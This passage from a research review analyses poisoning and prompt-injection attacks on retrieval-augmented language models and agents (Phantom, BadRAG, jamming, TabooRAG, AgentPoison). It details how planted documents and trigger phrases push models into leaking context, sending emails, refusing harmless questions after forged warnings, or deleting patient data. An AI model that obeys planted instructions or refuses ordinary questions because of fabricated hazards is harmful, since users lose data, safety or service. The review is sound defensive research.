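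The same model's behaviour varied widely from one attack to another. On a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, Qwen-3-235B leaked its context on 0.5 percent of queries under one attack and 98.5 percent under another. GPT-5.1's rates ranged from 4 to 99 percent. The models seem to refuse certain ways of asking, because if they had learned that copying out their context was harmful in itself, they should have resisted both attacks.

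In both studies the attacker types the request, whereas Phantom puts it in a retrieved document. A model could reasonably follow a request from its user and ignore the same request in a document. The results therefore show that models don't treat copying as forbidden, but not how readily they follow instructions in a retrieved document.

The second half of the idea is in worse shape. At first sight, Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, seems to support it. Rashidi planted instructions in the tool results that an agent running on GPT-4o-mini read, and suggests that safety training suppressed deletions and other high-privilege actions more reliably than the forwarding of data. But there were only four scenarios of each type. With commanding language, the attack worked in three of the four email scenarios and two of the four deletion scenarios,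 a difference of one. With neutral wording, the order reversed, to one and two. (Claude Haiku 4.5 followed no planted instruction of any type, partly because it often answered without calling a tool at all.)

A much larger study suggests the opposite. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the files, terminal output and other material that command-line agents read. The instructions included stealing login keys, creating administrator accounts and inserting backdoors. Across 19 models, the attacks succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average, yet no model explicitly refused in more than 1 percent of runs.

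Roughly four in five attacks failed, but hardly any failed because the model refused. In the other cases, the agent may have ignored the instruction, never encountered it, or broken down for unrelated reasons. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3 percent of runs, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it often carried out planted instructions as if they were legitimate steps in the task. It still finished the user's task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs, which would give the user little reason to investigate.

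One way to reconcile this with Phantom is that a threat is recognisable from the text alone, whereas creating an administrator account or sending an email can be harmful in one setting and routine in another. If that is right, how serious the harm is matters less than whether it is visible in the words or depends on context. Phantom's results fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it by changing only the goal while keeping the model and planted document the same.

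### Models the attacker cannot open

An attacker who doesn't have the generator's parameters can either reuse a string optimised for another model or rely on the command alone. Chaudhari and colleagues tried reusing strings for the biased-opinion goal and report some transfer between models. A fairer comparison is with how well each model followed the command without any string, which they also report.

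| Trigger | Gemma-7B, command alone | Gemma-7B, string made for Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B, command alone | Vicuna-7B, string made for Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41.3% | 28.0% | 57.3% | 29.3% |
| LeBron James | 50.7% | 62.7% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Xbox | 40.0% | 29.3% | 68.0% | 46.7% |

*Biased-opinion success in Phantom with no string and with a string made for a different model.*

The borrowed string lowered success in four of the six cases. It also lowered success on Gemma-2B for all three names, whichever of the two models it came from, and made almost no difference on Llama 3 8B. The command seems to transfer between models, but the string mostly doesn't help on a model it wasn't made for.

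Against commercial models, Chaudhari and colleagues used only the command, with refusal as the goal. They tested two older OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 50.7 to 68 percent of triggered queries, depending on the name, and GPT-4 refused 10.7 to 25.3 percent. Phantom reports no refusal rate without the attack for either model. This matters most for GPT-4, because its rates overlap with those of Llama 3 8B, which refused 6.7 to 18.6 percent of the same kinds of queries with no attack. GPT-4 may therefore have refused some of the queries even without the attack.

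Chaudhari and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lower figures to its additional safety controls. That explanation fits poorly when the attack's goal is refusal, because declining to answer a question about Netflix is harmless and safety training, if anything, makes models more likely to decline. Two later attacks, BadRAG and TabooRAG, depend on that tendency. GPT-4 may have been better at treating the retrieved passages as material for an answer rather than as instructions.

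Stronger models were not always better at resisting malicious instructions. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, a 2024 test of agents that use tools, compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with the stronger GPT-4o. When the malicious instruction was part of the user's prompt, GPT-4o refused more often (20 percent of the time against 3 percent) and the attack succeeded less often (60 percent against 98 percent). When the instruction was in a tool's output, GPT-4o refused less often (6.5 percent against 16.9 percent) and the attack succeeded more often (62 percent against 55 percent).

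### The test on NVIDIA's ChatRTX

All of these experiments used RAG systems that the researchers had assembled themselves. Chaudhari and colleagues also tested Phantom on a finished product, Chat with RTX (or ChatRTX), a free NVIDIA application that lets people with a recent NVIDIA graphics card question their own documents on their own computer. They kept the default settings, which retrieve four documents per query. The generator was a compressed version of Mistral 7B, and NVIDIA does not disclose the retriever.

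Chaudhari and colleagues therefore optimised the planted document against Contriever and hoped it would also work on the target's retriever. They left out the string for the generator and relied on the command alone, so the attack used no inside knowledge of the target's retriever or generator.

Phantom first tested the attack on the gaming articles that come with the application, using Xbox as the trigger. The planted document ranked first in the retrieval results, and the model's response began with a statement that it hates Xbox, followed by the answer.

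The second test was closer to a real leak. Chaudhari and colleagues loaded roughly 50,000 emails from the Enron collection, a standard research dataset, and added one file containing the planted document. The trigger was a common word that appears often in those emails. When they asked for financial tips without using the word, the application did not retrieve the planted document and answered normally. When similar questions included the word, the application retrieved the document and the model printed its entire context, including the emails in it. They reported the attack to NVIDIA.

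Phantom demonstrates the attack on ChatRTX with a handful of screenshots but doesn't report how many queries or documents were tried, so the success rate is unknown. There are two reasons to expect a lower rate elsewhere. Documents made for Contriever rarely transferred to other retrievers in Phantom's controlled tests, so ChatRTX's retriever may happen to resemble Contriever. The collection was also small, and a planted document competes with far fewer texts among 50,000 emails than among the 8 million passages of MS MARCO.

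ChatRTX runs on one person's computer and shows its answers to that person, who could have opened the emails anyway. The attacker would gain something only if people with different access rights shared the application, or if the model could send text out, for example through the email function in the earlier experiment. Chaudhari and colleagues tested that function and the Enron emails in separate experiments, on different models.

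## Turning safety training into refusals: BadRAG and TabooRAG

Phantom's attacker has to overcome a model's safety training to make it produce a threat. An attacker who wants a refusal can instead use that training, by planting a document that makes a harmless question look dangerous, private or illegal. When the document is retrieved, the model declines to answer. Researchers call this weakness over-refusal, and attacks that exploit it may work better on more cautious models.

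### BadRAG: a topic as the trigger

*BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) widened the trigger from a single word to a topic. If the topic is the US Republican Party, the attacker collects terms common in coverage of it, such as "Trump", "red states" and "pro-life". Any query that contains one of these terms should retrieve a poisoned passage.

Xue and colleagues first fit a separate passage p to each term t, using token swaps much like Phantom's. The loss is the average, over sample queries q, of

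log(1 + Σᵢ exp(sim(qᵢ, p) − sim(q ⊕ t, p))),

where the sum runs over clean queries qᵢ. A clean query adds a lot to the loss if it scores nearly as high as the triggered query, and almost nothing if it scores far lower. The search therefore works hardest on the clean queries most likely to retrieve the passage by mistake, whereas Phantom's loss weights them all equally. Neither loss contains the cut-off for the top k.

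A topic can have dozens of terms, and a separate poisoned passage for each would be conspicuous. Xue and colleagues therefore cluster passages with similar embeddings, take the central passage of each cluster, and optimise it again for all the terms in that cluster. With ten of these merged passages, the retriever ranked a poisoned passage first for 98.2 percent of triggered queries on Natural Questions. When they instead optimised every passage for all the terms at once, the rate was 29.6 percent with ten passages and only 71.5 percent with 200.

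| Retriever | Triggered queries, top 1 | Triggered queries, top 10 | Clean queries, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.2–99.8% | 99.1–100% | 0.12–0.54% |
| ANCE | 16.3–63.9% | 29.6–81.5% | 0.09–0.35% |
| DPR | 13.9–22.8% | 16.9–42.9% | 0.11–0.29% |

*Share of queries that retrieve at least one BadRAG passage; ranges cover three datasets.*

The last column shows how often clean queries retrieve the poisoned passages, which Phantom does not report. Even with Contriever, the passages reached the top ten for less than 1 percent of clean queries.

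The high success rate again depends on Contriever, though. DPR resisted best on Natural Questions and ANCE on MS MARCO, the datasets they were each trained on. This fits Ben-Tov and Sharif's suspicion that retrievers are weaker on kinds of queries they were not trained on.

Xue and colleagues describe ten passages as 0.04 percent of the corpus, which is about right for their smallest collections, such as SQuAD with 23,215 passages. But the 98.2 percent figure comes from Natural Questions, which has 2.6 million passages, so ten passages are about 0.0004 percent of it.

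Calling the trigger a "topic" also overstates what BadRAG tested. For the question-answering tests, Xue and colleagues inserted the collected terms at random into existing questions. This shows that a list of words can work as a trigger, but not that the attack would work on a question about Republicans that uses none of those words.

### A reason to refuse, or a slanted reading list

BadRAG pairs this retrieval method with two kinds of payload. One, "Alignment as an Attack," uses a passage that presents the retrieved material as private, so that a model trained to protect private information refuses to answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 refused 0.01 percent of clean queries and 74.6 percent of triggered ones, and its accuracy fell from 92.6 to 19.1 percent. Llama 2 refused 82.9 percent of triggered queries, and Claude 3 Opus refused 99.5 percent.

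A random political term in a trivia question might confuse a model even without a poisoned passage, but this probably explains little of the rise in refusals. When Xue and colleagues instead planted a plain command to ignore the context, GPT-4 refused only 2.38 percent of triggered queries.

The number of passages may matter more. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, found this kind of privacy passage completely ineffective when they planted only one. BadRAG planted ten, and several may have been retrieved at once. Xue and colleagues report how often at least one was retrieved, but not how many were.

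"Selective-Fact as an Attack" plants real but one-sided news articles. With critical articles about Donald Trump in the knowledge base, the share of negative answers GPT-4 gave about him rose from 0.22 to 72 percent. The share rose from 3 to 79.2 percent for TikTok and from 0 to 29.7 percent for queries about Chinese people. The average quality rating of the answers about Trump fell only slightly, from 7.56 to 7.31 out of 10. When the planted text was negative material written for the attack instead of real articles, only 4.19 percent of answers were negative.

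The 72 percent includes mild criticism, because ChatGPT rated each answer from −5 to +5 and any score below zero counted as negative. Whether the model malfunctioned is also debatable, since a RAG system is supposed to reflect what it retrieves.

Alignment as an Attack works only if the passage triggers the model's safety training, a reaction that would make Selective-Fact as an Attack fail. Claude 3 Opus had the highest refusal rates of the three models and the lowest rates of negative answers. This hints that models more vulnerable to the first attack are less vulnerable to the second, but three models are too few to establish a trade-off.

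### Jamming, and why it weakened

Shafran and colleagues developed an attack called jamming, which plants one document for each question. The document begins with the question itself, so the retriever returned it more than 97 percent of the time. The attacker finds the remaining 50 tokens by trial and error, asking the target system the question and keeping the token swaps that bring its answer closer to a typical refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the retriever or the generator, but must send a great many queries.

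Jamming blocked 28 to 73 percent of the questions that six small open models had previously answered. The jamming documents transferred poorly, succeeding at most 19 percent of the time on another of the six models and at most 13 percent of the time on larger models such as GPT-4o.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, repeated the attack on nine models, optimising it against each one directly. The attack blocked 63.7 percent of questions from Natural Questions on Llama 3 8B and 49.4 percent on Ministral 3 8B, but 21.5 to 29.8 percent on the other seven models, which include GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

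They attribute the decline to newer models ignoring meaningless strings in their context. The retriever still returned the jamming document for 96.3 percent of the questions put to GPT-5.2, so retrieval did not cause the decline. The strings also depend on the exact prompt used during the search. With a different general-purpose prompt template, success fell to between 3.4 and 15.2 percent. Some newer models are still vulnerable, including Ministral 3 8B, which dates from December 2025.

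MutedRAG, a cruder attack, has fared worse. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, put an openly harmful request in the document so that the model's guardrails would reject the whole prompt. In the retest, this blocked 74.8 percent of questions on Llama 3 8B but 5.6 percent on GPT-5.2. Real attackers have tried the same trick outside RAG. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a case from Ukraine in which a comment in a malicious script seemed designed to make an AI code scanner refuse to continue. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) tested text planted in malware and found that the best techniques, not all of which aim for refusal, worked in about 35 percent of test runs.

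### TabooRAG: one warning for many models

Li, Wang and colleagues instead propose TabooRAG, in which a language model writes a document that links a harmless question to an invented hazard. The document contains neither gibberish nor instructions. In their example, the question asks which tea brands are safe, and the document describes investigations into contaminated tea.

The attacker tests each draft on a substitute RAG system with made-up competing passages. A draft passes if fewer than three of those passages outrank it and the substitute model then refuses to answer. If it fails, the writing model gets the reason and tries again, for up to 40 attempts. The attacker never queries the real target.

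In TabooRAG, as in PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses a question in advance and makes a document for it, so Q_T contains only that question and some of its rewordings. TabooRAG therefore does not use a trigger in the strict sense.

Li, Wang and colleagues took 200 questions each from Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA. They measured success only on questions the model had answered before the attack. The attack's success rate averaged 66.2 percent, ranging from 46 percent for Qwen3 32B on MS MARCO to 94.5 percent for GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA. The reported percentages imply that GPT-5.2 had answered only about 65 of the 200 HotpotQA questions, so the highest figure comes from a small and unusual sample.

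Dividing success by retrieval shows where the older attacks fail.

| Attack | Document retrieved | Question blocked | Blocked, given retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabooRAG | 82.4% | 76.3% | 93% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted to cause refusals | 89.1% | 42.8% | 48% |
| Jamming | 96.3% | 21.5% | 22% |
| MutedRAG | 94.4% | 5.6% | 6% |

*Results for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions; the last column is calculated from the other two. PoisonedRAG plants five documents per question and the others one.*

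Documents made on one model also blocked between 42.3 and 85.2 percent of questions on the others. Those made on Llama 3 8B worked better on GPT-5.2 (83.3 percent) than on Llama 3 8B itself (77.6 percent).

Li, Wang and colleagues explain this by "alignment homogeneity", meaning that safety-trained models from different makers have similar criteria for what is risky. As further evidence, they show that the same documents tend to succeed or fail across models. After they removed differences in average success, one shared factor accounted for 36.6 percent of the variation in outcomes. Similar risk criteria would produce that pattern, but so would differences in how convincing the documents are, since a well-made false warning should work better on any model that treats it as true.

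GPT-5.2 also wrote the documents in the main tests, which may have made them especially effective against GPT-5.2. When Qwen3 32B wrote them, the success rate against GPT-5.2 fell substantially, to 60.2 percent on Natural Questions, 56.2 percent on MS MARCO and 69.2 percent on HotpotQA. The attack therefore does not depend on the target model writing the poisoned documents.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
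|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rephrasing the question | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Prompt-Guard, which detects planted instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Removing passages that don't fit the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Checking whether the passages justify the refusal | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Plausibility filter on new documents | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Fake-news filter on new documents | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

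*TabooRAG's success against GPT-5.2 under each defence.*

No defence worked well on all three datasets. Perplexity didn't separate the documents from clean ones either.

### Safety training or poor calibration?

The older studies' evidence that safety training itself causes these refusals is weaker than their conclusions suggest. Xue and colleagues attribute Claude 3's very high refusal rate to its stronger alignment. Shafran and colleagues point out that Llama 2 7B, which the DecodingTrust benchmark ranked as the most trustworthy of three models, was also the easiest to jam. Each comparison covers only three models, which differ in many other ways, and Shafran and colleagues found no such correlation on other safety benchmarks.

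Jamming also worked about equally well for all three kinds of refusal. Averaged over all the main settings, the success rate was 50 percent for "not enough information", 51 percent for "unsafe" and 48 percent for "false or misleading". If safety training were the main cause, the "unsafe" refusal should have been easier to induce. The comparison is rough, though, because the search stopped whenever the system output "I don't know", regardless of which refusal was targeted.

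TabooRAG provides better evidence that safety training plays a part. GPT-5.2 still failed to answer 77.8 percent of questions when Li, Wang and colleagues added every passage known to contain the answer, so missing information does not explain these failures. With the same passages added, the rate for the adapted PoisonedRAG attack fell to 3.7 percent. They also took 212 cases in which a model had said "I don't know" and removed the instruction to use those words, and in 206 of them the model then refused explicitly.

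But a model can be willing to refuse without refusing at the wrong time. Suppose it gives probability p to an answer being harmful, and let H be the cost of a harmful answer and R the cost of a needless refusal. Refusing makes sense when pH > (1 − p)R, or

p > R / (R + H).

If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse once the probability that its answer would be harmful exceeds 10 percent. A planted warning can exploit a model that sets this threshold too low or raises its estimate of that probability too far on weak evidence. Better training could correct both of these calibration errors. A forged warning that looks just like a real one is harder to deal with, because it is then reasonable for the model to raise its estimate.

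MutedRAG's decline is good evidence for the calibration view. Llama 3 8B and GPT-5.2 both have safety training, but only the older Llama 3 8B usually refused a harmless question when a document contained a harmful request. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text in retrieved passages caused models to refuse harmless questions, and that the extent of the effect depended on each model's alignment. They reduced these refusals while preserving legitimate ones by adjusting the model's internal representations as it ran.

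More caution did not consistently help TabooRAG either. A safety-focused prompt raised its success rate on four of the nine models and lowered it on five, and the average barely changed, from 68.3 to 68.7 percent. Most of the refusals look like mistakes, since GPT-5.2 itself classed 508 of the 600 questions as far from any risk, and even a genuine warning would rarely justify refusing to answer those.

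The results suggest that these refusals come more from poor calibration than from an unavoidable side effect of safety training. Some mistaken refusals are probably unavoidable, because a model often cannot determine from a document alone whether the court order or contamination scare it describes is real. For the same reason, checking whether the passages justified the refusal hardly helped, since the checking model received the same false warning. None of the BadRAG, jamming and TabooRAG experiments compared the same model with and without safety training, which would test the explanation directly.

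### Why refusal is the easier goal

An attack that aims for a refusal succeeds whatever wording or reason the model gives, while leakage requires the model to reproduce particular text and tool misuse requires a correctly formed call to the right function. Consistent with this, Phantom's plain command got Llama 3 8B to refuse more often than to send unrequested emails, although some of those refusals would have happened anyway.

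RAG systems also allow the model to refuse. The prompts in the jamming and TabooRAG experiments, for example, told it to say "I don't know" if it could not find an answer. When Shafran and colleagues planted a direct instruction to refuse, Llama 2 13B stopped answering 90 percent of Natural Questions queries if the stated reason was missing information, compared with 55 percent if it was safety.

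For a false warning to work, the model only has to treat it as true, whereas an attacker who wants the model to send an email or copy a passage must usually get it to follow an instruction. As with Phantom's commands, the other retrieved passages rarely contradict the warning.

The attacker gains less from a refusal because no data leaves the system. But Shafran and colleagues note that users see refusals routinely and that a refusal contains no claim to fact-check, so users have little reason to suspect an attack.

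## Trigger phrases inserted into the query: AgentPoison

In Phantom and BadRAG, the attacker picks trigger words that people already use and has to accept whatever effect those words have on a query's embedding. In AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024), the attacker instead designs the trigger phrase and plants documents containing it. This makes retrieval much easier to control, but someone has to insert the phrase into the victim's query.

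AgentPoison targets agents that work from stored examples, usually a memory of past tasks. Each example pairs an earlier query with how the agent handled it. The retriever compares a new query with the stored ones and passes the closest pairs to the language model, which tends to imitate them. The attacker plants examples that pair an ordinary query containing the trigger with a harmful action.

Phantom's attacker must find a text that scores well against any query containing a given word. In AgentPoison, the triggered query and the planted query already share a phrase, and the same encoder embeds both, so the attacker only needs a phrase that dominates the embedding whatever else the query is about.

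### Four aims, two of them constraints

Let q₁, …, qₙ be ordinary queries, t the trigger and E the encoder. Let c₁, …, c_N be the centres of the clusters that the legitimate stored queries form in the embedding space, and m the average embedding of the triggered queries. Chen and colleagues want four things from the trigger:

- Triggered queries lie far from clean ones. U(t), the average of ‖E(qᵢ ⊕ t) − cⱼ‖ over all i and j, should be large.
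- Triggered queries lie close together. C(t), the average of ‖E(qᵢ ⊕ t) − m‖, should be small.
- They lead to the target action. A(t), the average probability that the model takes this action after reading the query and the retrieved examples, should be high.
- They read naturally. R(t), the logarithm of a triggered query's perplexity, should be low.

The search then minimises

−U(t) + λC(t), subject to A(t) ≥ a and R(t) ≤ r,

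where λ sets the weight of closeness, and a and r are thresholds.

When triggered queries are far from clean ones, few legitimate examples compete with the planted ones, and a handful of planted examples can serve every triggered query if those queries are also close to each other. But U(t) measures only the average distance from the clean clusters, so a triggered query can score well while sitting next to one of them. If the clean clusters are at 0 and 10 on a line, a triggered query at 11 has an average distance of 6 and one at 5 has an average distance of 5, so the query at 11 scores higher. With hundreds of dimensions there is usually room to be far from every cluster, so this may rarely matter.

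The first two aims depend only on the encoder, so the attacker can use its gradients to optimize for them. The target action also depends on which examples the retriever returns and on a language model that the attacker may reach only through an API, so the attacker has to test candidate triggers by running them. The wording only has to be as natural as that of real queries, because making it more natural doesn't help the attack. Treating the target action and natural wording as constraints lets the search focus on retrieval.

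The search starts from a phrase that a language model writes to suit the agent's task. At each step, it picks a random position in the phrase and uses gradients, much as HotFlip does, to find 500 promising replacement tokens. It draws 100 of these, favouring those that GPT-2 scores as more natural, and keeps the ones that either meet the threshold for the target action or make that action at least as likely as the current trigger does. The constraints are soft in practice, since a candidate can pass without meeting the threshold or any fixed standard of naturalness.

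### Driving, questions and health records

Agent-Driver uses a language model and 23,000 stored driving situations to plan a car's movements. Chen and colleagues planted 20 examples with a six-token trigger intended to make the car stop suddenly. They also attacked a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and looking things up. It used 10,000 Wikipedia passages to answer questions from StrategyQA, a test of multi-step commonsense reasoning. They planted four examples with a five-token trigger intended to produce a wrong or unhelpful answer. The third agent, EHRAgent, writes code to query hospital records. They planted two examples with a two-token trigger intended to make it delete patient data.

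Chen and colleagues put the planted share below 0.1 percent. That holds for the first two agents, but for EHRAgent the share was about 0.3 percent, or two planted examples out of 700. EHRAgent's memory normally starts with four examples, but they enlarged it to 700 because almost every attack succeeded against a memory that small.

The planted examples for question answering and health records show a bad response to an ordinary query, but those for driving show correct responses. Chen and colleagues added the trigger to real situations in which stopping was the right decision, so that the model might treat the phrase itself as a reason to stop. Someone checking these examples for errors would find only an odd phrase. The driving examples also contain no instruction, so a safety-trained model has little reason to refuse.

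Each agent ran on two language models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 3, and with two retrievers, one trained separately and one trained jointly with a language model. That makes twelve settings. The comparison covers four other ways of choosing a trigger:

- GCG, the jailbreak search that Phantom also adapts, here optimised for the target action.
- AutoDAN, a jailbreak method that produces readable text.
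- CPA, the corpus poisoning attack by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues.
- *BadChain* (2024), in which a language model simply supplies a phrase of rare words.

### What the 80 percent measures

Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that the attack's average success rate is at least 80 percent on each agent. Only one of their three measures of success fits that claim.

Retrieval success, which averages 81.2 percent, is the share of triggered queries for which every retrieved example is planted. The target-action rate, 59.4 percent, is the share of those successful retrievals in which the agent produces the harmful action. End-to-end success, 62.6 percent, is the share of all triggered queries that end in the harmful result, such as a planned path that strays too far from the safe one. Clean accuracy is the share of clean queries that the agent handles correctly.

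| Agent | Retrieval | Target action, given retrieval | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% |
| Health records | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% |

*AgentPoison's success by agent, averaged over four settings each; calculated from the published results.*

The claim about "each agent" is wrong even for retrieval, because the question-answering agent reached only 63.8 percent. However, the retrieval measure is stricter than Phantom's, since it requires every retrieved document to be planted, not just one of the five. Chen and colleagues chose it because some agents select a single example from those retrieved, and because some defences compare the answers that different documents support, which only helps if at least one document was not planted.

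On their project page, Chen and colleagues also claim at least 60 percent success with a single planted example and a single-token trigger. The paper's experiments tested these two conditions separately. One planted example with a four-token trigger gave 62 percent retrieval, and a one-token trigger with 32 planted examples gave 79 percent. Under the strict definition, one planted example can succeed only if the agent retrieves just one example.

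AgentPoison's reported end-to-end success rate is higher than its other two rates imply. Retrieval succeeded 81.2 percent of the time, and the agent produced the target action in 59.4 percent of successful retrievals. Together these would give an end-to-end rate of about 48 percent, but the reported rate is 62.6 percent. The gap is widest for health records with Llama 3 and the jointly trained retriever, where the agent produced the target action in 7.7 percent of successful retrievals but the end-to-end rate was 68.9 percent.

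Some of the excess could come from partial retrieval, which counts as a retrieval failure but can still mislead the model. Some probably has nothing to do with the planted examples, because the question-answering agent got 44 percent of questions wrong without any attack, and a wrong answer is the attacker's goal. In one setting, all the retrieved examples were BadChain's for just 1.2 percent of queries and the agent never produced the target action, yet BadChain scored 45.1 percent end to end. Without an attack, the agent got 49 percent of questions wrong in that setting.

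| Attack | Retrieval | End-to-end | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Not reported | 65.9% |
| GCG | 20.0% | 39.2% | 63.2% |
| BadChain | 27.1% | 41.6% | 62.0% |
| AutoDAN | 47.7% | 43.7% | 60.8% |
| CPA | 58.1% | 48.7% | 59.9% |
| AgentPoison | 81.1% | 62.6% | 65.9% |

*Averages over all twelve settings, calculated from the published results.*

AgentPoison is clearly the best of the five methods and the only one that leaves average clean accuracy intact. Accuracy did fall by four points in one question-answering setting, but gains on health records offset this in the average. GCG reached 39 percent end-to-end success with a quarter of AgentPoison's retrieval success, so a good part of AgentPoison's 62.6 percent would likely have occurred without an attack. An end-to-end figure for the unattacked agents would have shown how much.

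Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, avoid this problem by counting an attack as successful only if the agent completes the task with a clean memory and fails it with a poisoned one.

Like Phantom, AgentPoison needs the encoder's parameters to compute gradients. But its triggers transferred to other encoders much better than Phantom's documents did, including to an OpenAI encoder available only through an API. Chen and colleagues suggest that a phrase that maps to an empty region of one encoder's embedding space tends to do so for other encoders trained on similar data. The planted and triggered queries also share the phrase word for word, which probably helps because it should raise their similarity under almost any encoder.

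### The price of natural wording

Chen and colleagues removed the aims one at a time to see what each contributes, using GPT-3.5 and the separately trained retriever. Removing the term for distance from clean queries had the largest effect, lowering retrieval from 80 to 57.4 percent on driving and from 65.5 to 25.5 percent on question answering. Clean accuracy also fell further on all three agents without this term than without the closeness term, although they describe clean accuracy as more sensitive to closeness.

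Removing the requirement for natural wording gives a rough price for this kind of stealth.

| Agent | Wording | Perplexity | Retrieval | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Natural | 14.8 | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Driving | Unrestricted | 36.6 | 83.5% | 57.7% |
| Question answering | Natural | 76.6 | 65.5% | 58.6% |
| Question answering | Unrestricted | 81.8 | 67.7% | 52.8% |
| Health records | Natural | 505.0 | 98.9% | 58.3% |
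| Health records | Unrestricted | 955.4 | 95.4% | 70.5% |

*AgentPoison with and without the requirement that triggered queries read naturally.*

Requiring the trigger to read naturally weakened the attack only slightly on the driving task. It cut perplexity by more than half, while retrieval success fell by 3.5 points and end-to-end success by less than one point. On health records, end-to-end success fell by 12 points even though retrieval success rose slightly, so the loss must have come after retrieval. On question answering, the attack did better with the requirement than without it.

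The health-record figure is hard to interpret. The test had only 100 queries, so chance could account for part of the 12-point gap. Also, when Chen and colleagues instead removed the target-action requirement, end-to-end success on the same agent rose to 83.6 percent, even though that requirement is meant to make the harmful action more likely. Each search produces a different phrase, and some phrases may happen to work better on a given agent. Repeating the search many times would show how much of the gap comes from natural wording and how much from chance.

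AgentPoison uses a trigger of two to six tokens, far fewer than the 128 tokens of gibberish Phantom needed for a planted document. A short trigger is enough because the attacker puts the same phrase in both the query and the planted text that the retriever compares with it.

### Filters that look for garbled text

Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on incoming queries and, separately, rephrasing of the whole query.

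| Attack and agent | No filter | Perplexity filter | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, driving | 56.8% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| GCG, driving | 37.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| BadChain, driving | 44.0% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| AgentPoison, question answering | 58.6% | 61.2% | 62.0% |
| AgentPoison, health records | 58.3% | 59.6% | 17.0% |

*End-to-end success; the "no filter" column comes from the main experiment with GPT-3.5 and the separately trained retriever.*

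On the driving agent, the perplexity filter almost completely stopped GCG but left AgentPoison with most of its success. It also cut the agent's clean accuracy from 91.1 to 74 percent, a relative loss of 19 percent. AgentPoison's success rate fell by 17 percent in relative terms, so discarding queries at random would have worked about as well against it.

This is expected when the attacker optimises for the same quantity that the filter measures. GCG's search ignores fluency, so its triggers stand out. BadChain's rare words are odd but grammatical, and the filter barely affected them either. A filter for garbled text therefore detects triggers from searches that ignore fluency, and passing it is poor evidence that a query is clean. AgentPoison's triggered queries still have unusual embeddings, because the attack pushes them into an empty region of the embedding space. A tight group of stored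 queries far from all the others might be a better warning sign, though Chen and colleagues don't test this.

Rephrasing worked much better on the health records agent, where it cut end-to-end attack success from 58.3 to 17 percent without harming clean accuracy. This result appears only in the paper's appendix, while the main text covers the two agents on which rephrasing did little. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword only the trigger while keeping its meaning, and the attack on health records still succeeded 50 percent of the time. The results probably differ because a model rewording a whole medical query can drop the trigger's two irrelevant words, while a model told to reword only the trigger has to replace them.

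The question-answering results need more caution. Rephrasing the trigger appeared to raise retrieval from 65.5 to 94.4 percent, and inserting random letters into it, to 84.9 percent. Damaging a trigger shouldn't improve retrieval that much, so these tests probably differed from the main experiment in some other way.

### Who puts the phrase in the query?

Users wouldn't type an optimised trigger phrase by accident, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how it gets into the query. They rely on a standard assumption from earlier backdoor research, which *BadChain* describes more fully. A user might use a malicious prompt-writing service, or an attacker might intercept the prompt by compromising the chatbot or a tool that formats its input.

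A browser extension is one realistic way to insert the trigger into a user's query. *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks*, by the browser security company LayerX, describes how an extension with access to a page's contents can read and change the text in the box where users type their prompts. LayerX demonstrated this on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. According to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*, Google did not consider this a software vulnerability.

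However, LayerX's extension wrote the malicious instruction directly into the input box. This supports the objection that Chang and colleagues raise against triggers in the user's query, because anyone who can alter the query can often give the instruction directly, without first poisoning a memory. The trigger is useful only if it achieves something that a direct instruction would not, such as passing a check that looks for instructions.

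AgentPoison does not test a direct order alone. The closest comparison is AutoDAN, whose search produced phrases that read as plain commands when paired with GPT-3.5 and the separately trained retriever. In that setting, AutoDAN scored 53.6 percent on driving, against AgentPoison's 56.8 percent. On health records, AutoDAN scored 27.4 percent and AgentPoison 58.3 percent. AutoDAN also used planted examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order, but it suggests that a designed trigger adds little on some agents and a great deal on others.

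Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, reject AgentPoison's assumptions that the attacker can write to the memory and alter other people's queries. Zhen Xiang co-wrote both papers, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible. In their attack, MINJA, the trigger is something the victim types anyway, such as a patient number. The attacker, an ordinary user, asks about that patient and attaches a misleading note, which leads the agent to reason about a different patient and store that reasoning. The attacker then repeats this with shorter and shorter notes until the stored query looks normal.

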